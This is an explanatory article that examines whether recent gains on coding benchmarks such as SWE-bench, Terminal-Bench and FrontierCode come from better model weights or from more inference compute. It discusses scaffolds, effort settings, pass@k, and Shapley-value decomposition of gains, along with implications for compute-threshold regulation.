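# Inference compute or a better model: what explains the gains of frontier coding models

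## What a coding benchmark score measures and what can raise it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. AI companies publish their language models' scores on these benchmarks, and the scores have risen fast. On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, the best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of a screened subset of them, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Over the same years, models began to do far more work per task. They write out long reasoning before they act, run programs and read the results, try again, and sometimes split a task among several copies of themselves. A higher score can therefore come from a better model, more computation per task, or both, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

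### From a bug report to a grade

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user files an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature), and a developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change that often includes new tests. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass.

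OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of these tasks, which concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user passed the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS`, expecting an algebraic expression back, but the function crashed because it used a variable before giving it a value. The system under test receives the issue text and the codebase, then submits a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. An average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average human fix changes 33 lines, so a good part of the job is finding the code to change.

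The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the system never saw. Some tests failed on the old code and should now pass. In the SymPy task, the only such test checks that `kernS` returns the correct expression. Others passed before and must still pass, to catch patches that break something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Hidden tests can be unfair. In one task, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings, but to pass the test, the code must give a warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the issue. OpenAI had 93 developers screen a sample of the tasks for such faults and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified. With the best scaffold available, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Because the choice of tasks alone can change a score this much, only results on the same version of a benchmark are comparable.

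### How developers make a model and how it runs

The system is built around a language model, a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast stock of text and code, which produces the base model. All later training is called post-training. For coding models, it consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Labs work on both stages at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, attributes the model it describes to research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

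The phrase "stronger base model" can therefore mean either a better network at the end of pretraining or a better finished product. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* uses "base model" for what Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safety restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses a clearer term for their successors, "the same underlying model". The difference matters because a lab can release a higher-scoring model by doing more reinforcement learning without changing the pretraining. The underlying model is the trained weights as released, including post-training, and the dispute over whether a better model or more computation explains the gains is about the model in this sense. The pretrained base model matters only for the narrower question of whether pretraining or post-training brought the improvement,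 and there is much less evidence on that.

A model's weights stay fixed after release. The model generates one token at a time from its context, the text it can read, which for Claude Fable 5 can run to a million tokens. It cannot open a file by itself. A program called the scaffold, or harness, sends it the issue and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to search the code for `kernS`. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the context, and the model writes its next call. On the SymPy task, the model might then read the function, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines, run the project's existing tests, and submit. A run on current benchmarks takes tens or hundreds of tool calls (Rogge, 2026, *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*).

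Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it works on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens or dollars. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens generated and $8 per million read, with a steep discount for text the model has already processed (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning longer before and between its actions, or by checking its own work, for instance by writing a test that reproduces a crash and running it again after the edit. Both lengthen one continuous attempt, which researchers call serial scaling. Parallel scaling divides the extra tokens among separate model runs. The scaffold can start several independent attempts at the same task and use a selector (a set of tests, a vote, or a model acting as judge) to pick the one to submit. Or a lead agent can hand parts of the job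 to subagents, separate instances of a model that each have their own context.

### What else stands behind the percentage

The first SWE-bench results show how much the scaffold, the program around the model, can matter. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files and pasted them into the prompt, and the model had to write its patch in one go, without a loop of tool calls. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. It solved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human fix had edited, and 5.9% when those files were cut down to the lines around the fix. This tripled the score with the weights unchanged, but it gave away part of the answer. Better scaffolds produced larger gains without such help. On SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI. Recent models may depend less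 on the scaffold. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday office-style tasks and found that average scores in five scaffolds differed by only 2.3 points, less than the difference between models.

Reasoning effort is a setting, with labels such as medium, high and max, that controls how much a model thinks. Two models at the same setting may do very different amounts of work. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, written as code, and paid 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max. The same drawing from the older GPT-6 Astra cost 18.37 cents at high and 63.21 cents at max. The newer model was therefore cheaper at high but more expensive at max, even though OpenAI had cut the price per token by a fifth. These are single runs, so the exact ratios mean little.

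Published tables tend to report each model's score at its best effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement gives the maximum score at any effort, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also uses each model's best setting. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort leads a general ranking that covers more than coding, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that it cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task there, with nearly four times the output tokens of the median model. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* notes that on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, runs at higher effort used far more tokens without a proportional gain in tasks solved. Evaluators cannot always keep the effort setting fixed, because some scaffolds change it on their own, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains.

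A token budget caps the tokens a model may use on one task. It affects the score because a run that reaches the cap ends even if the task is unfinished, and because a model that is told the cap can adjust its approach to fit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a test whose prompt states the budget along with the issue and the tools.

Allowing more attempts per task can also raise a score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over tasks. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. OpenAI reports both for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. Three extra attempts thus closed 12.8 points of the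 32.1-point gap between Sol's and Astra's single-attempt scores. Even this comparison favors Sol, because coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a user without the answer key would still have to find the correct attempt.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports the mean of three attempts per task, which makes the estimate of pass@1 steadier but does not raise it. The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, by contrast, lists simple loops alongside systems that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench's maintainers therefore keep a second list, "Bash Only", on which every model uses the same minimal scaffold with only a command line.

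A score reported for one model can include work done by another. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that look like hacking or dangerous biology, and in the runs described in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an older Claude model took over those it refused. Together the two models scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if the tasks the older model helped with are counted as failures.

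### Four benchmarks and their current scores

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 screened repair tasks. Scores have reached the mid-nineties, which leaves little room to measure further improvement, and the tasks have been public for years. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives contamination as a reason for dropping the benchmark, because scores had come to reflect how much of it a model had seen in training. Memorized answers are stored in the model's weights, so any comparison would count the gain from them as an improvement in the model.

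SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and more realistic than those in Verified but built in much the same way. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder lists Fable 5 at 80.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the tasks and estimating that about 30% are broken. A system that passed only sound tasks could score at most about 70%, so if the estimate is right, the top score must include passes on broken tasks. This is possible because some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

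Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, presents 89 tasks, each with its own environment, tests and human-written solution. One task in the current version is to rewrite part of a Python library for networks so that it runs at least 5,000 times faster with identical results. The maintainers revise the set continually. For version 4.0 they removed eight tasks, two of them because every current model solved them in all five attempts, and fixed 19 others, leaving 66 tasks. Fable 5 has scored 88.0% on version 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, so a score can't be interpreted without its version number. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 4.0 with 64.8% in the rankings that accompany Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

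Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. More than 20 experienced open-source developers worked on it, each spending over 40 hours per task. The prompts deliberately omit requirements that a careful engineer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in neighboring code, and the grading covers them. A solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score, so the result is not simply the share of tasks solved. On version 2.0, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

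The table gives some scores from 2026 with their conditions. Codex and Claude Code are the scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic sell with their own models. The version 3.0 results come from Terminal-Bench itself.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Effort, scaffold and other conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | Best result at any effort; OpenAI's research environment or API | OpenAI |
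| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | Codex | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | Claude Code | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | Max effort; older Claude models take over after refusals | Vals AI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | Best effort setting for the model | Cognition |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | Best effort setting for the model | Cognition |
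| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | Best result at any effort; extra instructions to write clean, mergeable code | OpenAI |

### The gain at the old budget

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, a gain of 20.6 points, with each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The weights changed between the two results, and the tokens spent per task and the scaffold may have changed too.

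Some results published by companies suggest that the weights matter a great deal. In Anthropic's report on Fable 5, quoted by Digital Applied (2026), the model at medium effort outscores every other model at any effort on FrontierCode. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Neither result establishes how much the weights matter, because "medium effort" doesn't specify a number of tokens, and output tokens are only part of what a long run uses.

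A precise version of the question needs a little notation. Let S(m, b, h) be the score of model m with budget b (counting every attempt and every subagent) in scaffold h, and let 0 mark the older system and 1 the newer. The published gain is

S(m₁, b₁, h₁) − S(m₀, b₀, h₀),

and the gain from changing the weights alone is

S(m₁, b₀, h₀) − S(m₀, b₀, h₀).

If the newest model ran with the older model's budget and scaffold, how much of the gain would remain?

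## Three explanations of the gains and the case for each

Researchers at the leading AI companies could answer this question by running their own models, but outsiders have to rely on public scores, prices and a few charts. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that most of the improvement came from using more compute each time a model runs, which companies have to pay for on every run. Others, including the chief scientists of Anthropic and OpenAI, credit better training. Training and inference compute may also depend on each other, in which case no single percentage describes either one's share.

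### The case for inference compute

For several years, AI companies improved their models by pretraining them with more and more computation. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that this computation grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Ord's first premise is that this growth then stalled. Reports from the labs described models much larger than GPT-4 that were only modestly more useful, possibly because developers were running out of high-quality text.

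The labs turned to reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering. Ord's second premise is that this training mainly makes long reasoning productive. The training also improves answers of a given length, but Ord attributes 63% to 92% of the gain on three mathematics and science tests to the longer reasoning.

Companies can also try to improve their models with more reinforcement learning, but Ord (2025) explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?* why this gets expensive. At first, reinforcement learning was such a small part of training that large increases added little to the total cost. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from two to eleven times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had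 reached that point by July 2025. The returns are also poor. From OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, Ord estimates that raising a score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times the inference compute, or about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

That leaves inference as the kind of computation with the most room to grow. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference on every task. Reasoning that is 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much each time.

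OpenAI has since published data that bear on the first premise. They give the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own codebase. Pretraining loss is closely related to perplexity, and it is lower the better a pretrained base model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On the fitted trend, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

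The slow stretch supports Ord's account of the period before October 2025. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The fast stretch makes Ord's argument hard to extend to 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as confirming that pretraining is still improving.

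Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the comparison with GPT-4 but would not explain a bend in the curve in 2026. Even if Ord's premise is true of computation, it could mislead, because better methods can lower the loss without a larger training run.

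### The case for a better model

People who credit the better model expect an older model to fall short of a newer one on many tasks, however many tokens it gets. If extra tokens explained most of the gains, the older model should come close with a large enough budget. On SRE-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks within four attempts than GPT-6 Astra solved in one. Four attempts is a small budget, though, so this result illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it.

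Newer models also often need fewer tokens to get the same result. Ord reports, for example, that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench. He thinks OpenAI probably used ten times as much reinforcement learning to achieve this, which makes it a poor return on training. But a customer who gets the same score with a third of the tokens has a better model, and similar savings in each generation would multiply.

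Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the most direct statement in favor of this explanation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training and building models, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outside estimates had been much higher.

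In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to exceed the figure. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with larger training runs and more data also contributing. This guess points in the same direction as Kaplan's statement.

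Inference could still account for large gains. Kaplan's figure covers the computation used to make the models, and a model trained with little computation can reach a high score by working on each task for a long time.

Kaplan's other evidence has the same limit. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly identical loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Kaplan credits reinforcement learning for the gains. But o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer and GPT-4o does not, so their scores include whatever the extra tokens added. Ord also found that longer reasoning explained most of the gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the losses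 were nearly identical, these improvements must have arisen after pretraining, but they could have come from better weights, more tokens, or both.

People who credit the model disagree about which stage of training improved it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that methods other than pretraining are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan offers GPT-4.5 as a counterexample, since it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

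Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* falls between the two positions. Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). On that estimate, roughly half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining, but the figure does not separate reinforcement learning from longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

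### The case that each depends on the other

Ord's second premise complicates any percentage split, including his own. If reinforcement learning is what lets a model use 30 times as many tokens productively, the extra tokens would achieve little without that training, which would itself achieve much less without them. Part of the gain therefore requires both, and an analyst could credit it to either.

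The timing of the gains does not help to separate the explanations. As Epoch AI explains in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, companies scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced models that write out their reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on other measures but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, where a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that this is because reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. Another possible reason is that newer models outperform older ones mainly when they have tools and can work at length. One index is not enough evidence to tell which reason is right.

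Inference compute can also improve the next model's weights. A company can let a model use a lot of compute on a set of problems, keep the correct answers, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality with less compute. It can then give the new model the same large amount of compute and repeat the cycle. Ord calls the two steps amplification and distillation. They suit programming well because tests can identify the programs that work. Reports suggest that OpenAI may have done something similar by training o3 on the output of many runs of o1.

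Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It started as a network with random weights, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used this network thousands of times to look ahead, and so chose better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, put the improved network back into the search, and repeated the cycle after every 25,000 games. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without the search, the network still reached 3,055.

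Inference compute contributed to both the 2,130-point difference and the 3,055 points that seem to come from the weights, because the network reached 3,055 by learning from earlier searches.

When Ord published the report in October 2025, he knew of no lab that had made the full cycle work for language models. He warned that the cycle might soon plateau, or succeed only in fields such as mathematics and coding. To the extent that it works for coding, an ability that takes many tokens in one generation of models will look like an improvement in the weights in the next. The measured shares will then depend on which generations an evaluator compares.

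### What depends on the answer

Running costs are the most immediate issue. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times the inference compute to reach the ability a rival gained through pretraining, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. If better weights explain the gains, the developer pays mainly for training, and each additional task can stay cheap.

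The answer also affects who can reach top performance, because customers with more money get better results when those results depend on spending per task. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute. Stolen weights would be worth less to a thief who wanted to run the model at scale, because the thief would still have to pay for inference. Ord notes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as information about making biological weapons. They could afford to spend a lot on each answer, and more models would be capable enough for their purpose.

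Several laws use training compute to decide which models or companies need closer oversight. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law SB 53 has one of 10²⁶. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for how inference can get around them, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

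Under the rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, because four orders of magnitude more inference compute adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the exponent. Its actual training compute would still be below both thresholds. The essay cautions against relying too heavily on the formula, because the benefit of inference compute varies by task, users can adjust the amount to the task, and costs shift from training to use. It also notes that many methods of the time stopped helping beyond some amount of inference compute, which limited how much they could improve a small model's performance.

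Kaplan's figure points to another weakness in the same thresholds, since better algorithms let a developer train a capable model without crossing them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models and said the company had been proposing 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

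A lower threshold would cover more of the efficiently trained models, but it could still miss small models that are run with a lot of inference compute. Regulators would need to test models with that much compute to find them. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute.

Ord and McCandlish also forecast different rates of progress. Ord observes that each equal gain in score tends to require multiplying the number of tokens. If inference drives progress, then progress should slow when companies and customers refuse to pay for the next multiplication, so Ord expects advanced AI to take longer to arrive. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up, even without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms. Repeated amplification and distillation could also speed up progress, and a company could do this internally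 for a long time, leaving outsiders unsure how capable its best system was.

### Where the explanations disagree

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions of fact:

- Does the newest model keep its lead when it has only the older model's token budget? If it keeps most of it, better weights explain most of the gain. A lead that is small at low budgets and grows with the budget would mean that the two causes work together.
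- Can an older model catch up with more tokens? Ord's reading of o3 and GPT-5 implies that about three times as many may be enough. People who credit the model expect the older one's score to level off first.
- How much better is a reasoning model than its base model when both write answers of the same length?
- With the weights fixed, how far can repeated attempts, self-checking and subagents raise a score if the system never learns which answers the real grader accepts?
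- Is the cost of AI work rising relative to what a human would charge for the same task? Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from such a rise.

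## How to divide a gain between the model and inference compute

Comparing the old and new models at the old model's budget gives one estimate of how much the better weights contribute. Comparing them at the new model's budget gives a second estimate, which is equally valid but can be very different. The estimates differ whenever one model gains more from extra tokens than the other.

### One gain, two answers

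Treat a score as a function S(m, b) of the model m and the token budget b, with the same scaffold throughout. Suppose two models get these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Low budget b₀ | High budget b₁ | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model m₀ | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| New model m₁ | 52% | 74% | 22 points |
| Gain from the new model | 12 points | 24 points | |

A leaderboard might show only the old model at its low budget (40%) and the new model at its high one (74%), a gain of 34 points. If an analyst changes the model first, the model accounts for 12 points and the larger budget for 22. If the analyst raises the budget first, the budget accounts for 10 points and the model for 24. The model's share of the gain is therefore 35% or 71%, depending on the order.

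The difference is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both causes are present:

I = S(m₁, b₁) − S(m₁, b₀) − S(m₀, b₁) + S(m₀, b₀) = 74 − 52 − 50 + 40 = 12.

So of the 34 points, 12 come from the model alone, 10 come from compute alone, and 12 need both. Two leaderboard entries show only the total, which would be the same if the new model scored 74% even at the low budget, or if the old model scored 74% at the high one. A third test, of the new model at the low budget, isolates the model's 12 points but leaves the other 22 undivided. Dividing those also requires a test of the old model at the high budget.

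In 2025, Anthropic published four such scores for one pair of models on SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing Claude 4* gives 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 80.2% for the same model with more compute. For the higher score, the scaffold collected several parallel attempts, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and had a scoring model pick from the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported 77.2% without the extra compute and 82.0% with it. Of the total gain of 9.3 points, 4.5 are due to the newer model if the model is changed before compute is added, and 1.8 if it is changed afterward. The interaction is −2.7 points, because the parallel attempts helped the older model more.

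These four scores aren't fully comparable. Sonnet 4 ran without extended thinking, while Sonnet 4.5 had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens and a prompt that urged it to use tools more than 100 times. Some of the 4.5 points that seem to come from the model may therefore come from compute. Anthropic also describes the number of attempts only as "multiple", so the two high-compute budgets may differ.

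On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the interaction has the opposite sign. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 as a single agent and 88.5% with multiple agents. For Claude Mythos 5, it lists 88.0% and 93.3%. Extra agents added 4.2 points to the older model's score and 5.3 to the newer model's, an interaction of 1.1 points.

### Averaging the two orders

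The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. In the invented example, the model gets (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 points and compute gets (10 + 22) / 2 = 16. With two causes, this splits the interaction equally between them.

*Compositional RL* (2026) justifies the rule in the usual way, as the only one that meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the whole gain. Interchangeable causes get equal credit. A cause that never changes the result gets no credit. If an analyst adds two benchmarks together, each cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares on the two.

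These conditions make the split consistent, but a user who switches to the new model gains 12 points at the low budget or 24 at the high one, not 18. Splitting the interaction equally is also a convention, and an analyst who thinks training made the large budget useful could credit the whole interaction to the model.

The split depends on the starting point too. If the low budget is zero tokens, neither model can solve anything there, so the old model goes from 0% to 50% and the new one from 0% to 74%. The model's contribution is 0 points at the low budget and 24 at the high one, or 12 on average, which leaves 62 of the 74 points for compute. Compute's share has risen from 47% to 84%, although the models are the same as before.

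The method also works for more than two causes, but each added cause doubles the number of scores needed. Adding the scaffold as a third cause requires eight scores. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with a small model. On a question-answering test, tool use had a share of 17.7 points and planning had a share of −2.9 points. A cause can therefore have a negative share, and using every component may not give the best score.

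*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had already used Shapley values in this way for training, splitting improvements in next-token prediction between larger training runs and better algorithms. Larger runs got 60% to 95% of the credit, depending on the pair of models. Algorithms got about 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 7% for the improvement from a 2018 network to GPT-3.

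Innovations and computation seem to interact strongly in training as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. An analyst could credit those gains to the innovations or to the extra computation that made them more effective.

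### Comparing whole curves

Two budgets per model are enough for a Shapley split, but a curve of score against spending holds more information. METR's July 2026 note on ability metrics reviews ways to summarize such curves, including the score at a fixed level of spending, the score at the plateau, the spending needed for a fixed score, and the returns to spending. This sketch uses invented scores for two models, A and B, at four levels of spending per task:

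```
75% |                                       B
70% |
65% |                           B
60% |                           A           A
55% |               A
50% |               B
45% |   A
40% |
35% |
30% |   B
    +---------------------------------------------
        $1          $10         $100        $1,000
```

Most benchmarks report scores at a fixed level of spending, and the level chosen can change which model leads. At $10, model A leads by 5 points, but at $100, model B leads by 5. METR considers a fixed-budget score good enough when scores level off early as spending increases, but less useful when they keep rising. Evaluators sometimes choose a low budget because at a higher one the models would solve nearly everything and their scores would be too close to tell them apart.

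Evaluators can instead spend enough on each model for its score to reach a plateau. Model A's score levels off at 60%. Model B's is still rising at $1,000, so evaluators can report only that it reaches at least 75%. They identify a plateau by checking whether the curve's slope has fallen below a chosen threshold, and a stricter threshold can produce a different result.

The spending needed to reach a fixed score is the most direct measure of whether an older model can catch up. If we interpolate linearly between the points, A reaches 50% for about $3 and B for $10. Only B reaches 65%, at $100.

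METR sees some reason to doubt that a single cost ratio can describe the whole improvement from an old model to a new one. One ratio would be enough if the new model were simply more efficient, because its curve would have the same shape as the old model's but lie further to the left. However, new models often seem to gain most at high spending, where they reach scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model at any price.

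Returns to spending are the slope of the curve. Many published curves rise by a roughly constant number of points each time spending grows tenfold, which gives

S = a + r log₁₀ b,

where r is the number of points per tenfold increase. Between $10 and $100, r is 5 for A and 15 for B, so B has the higher returns even though A scores higher at $10. For an old model with slope r₀ and a new one with slope r₁, the interaction follows directly:

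I = (r₁ − r₀) log₁₀(b₁ / b₀).

If the high budget in the earlier table is ten times the low one, then r₀ = 10, r₁ = 22 and I = 12. Over a hundredfold range with the same slopes, the interaction would be 24. An estimate of how much of a gain depends on both causes therefore means little without the range of budgets. METR also discusses metrics that compare agents with humans, such as the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent still matches a human with the same budget.

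### A clean experiment

To separate the causes, an evaluator should run every model at every budget in every scaffold. Three or more budgets are better than two, because an evaluator can't tell from two points whether a curve is flattening. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design, with six models in one scaffold and five runs per task under each feedback condition.

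Comparing models in one scaffold may not be enough. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds. In a minimal one, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, a gap of 32 points. In R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the two models were almost level, at 34.9% and 34.4%.

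Running every model in every scaffold is expensive, so *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) recommends a cheaper plan. Evaluators would run every new model in one reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. They would also need to keep each scaffold's version fixed. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) points to three SWE-bench submissions from different dates that were labelled with the same scaffold and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

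Repeated runs matter even more for an interaction than for a simple comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Scores from single runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models' sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

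If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the interaction has a standard error of 2 × 1.5 = 3 points with one run per score, because it combines four scores. With nine runs per score, the standard error falls to 1 point. Each Shapley share averages two differences, so its standard error is half that of the interaction. Anthropic averaged ten trials for Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, but if the other three Sonnet scores came from single runs with this much noise, the interaction of −2.7 could easily be due to chance.

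Small task sets make the problem worse. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer-service test in which changing the scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. But the test had only 15 tasks with one trial each, and the gap grew from one task to three.

Testing two models at three budgets with two scaffolds, nine times on each of 500 tasks, takes 54,000 attempts, nearly as many as Bjarnason and colleagues made. If the runs are long and the models expensive, few outsiders could pay for that.

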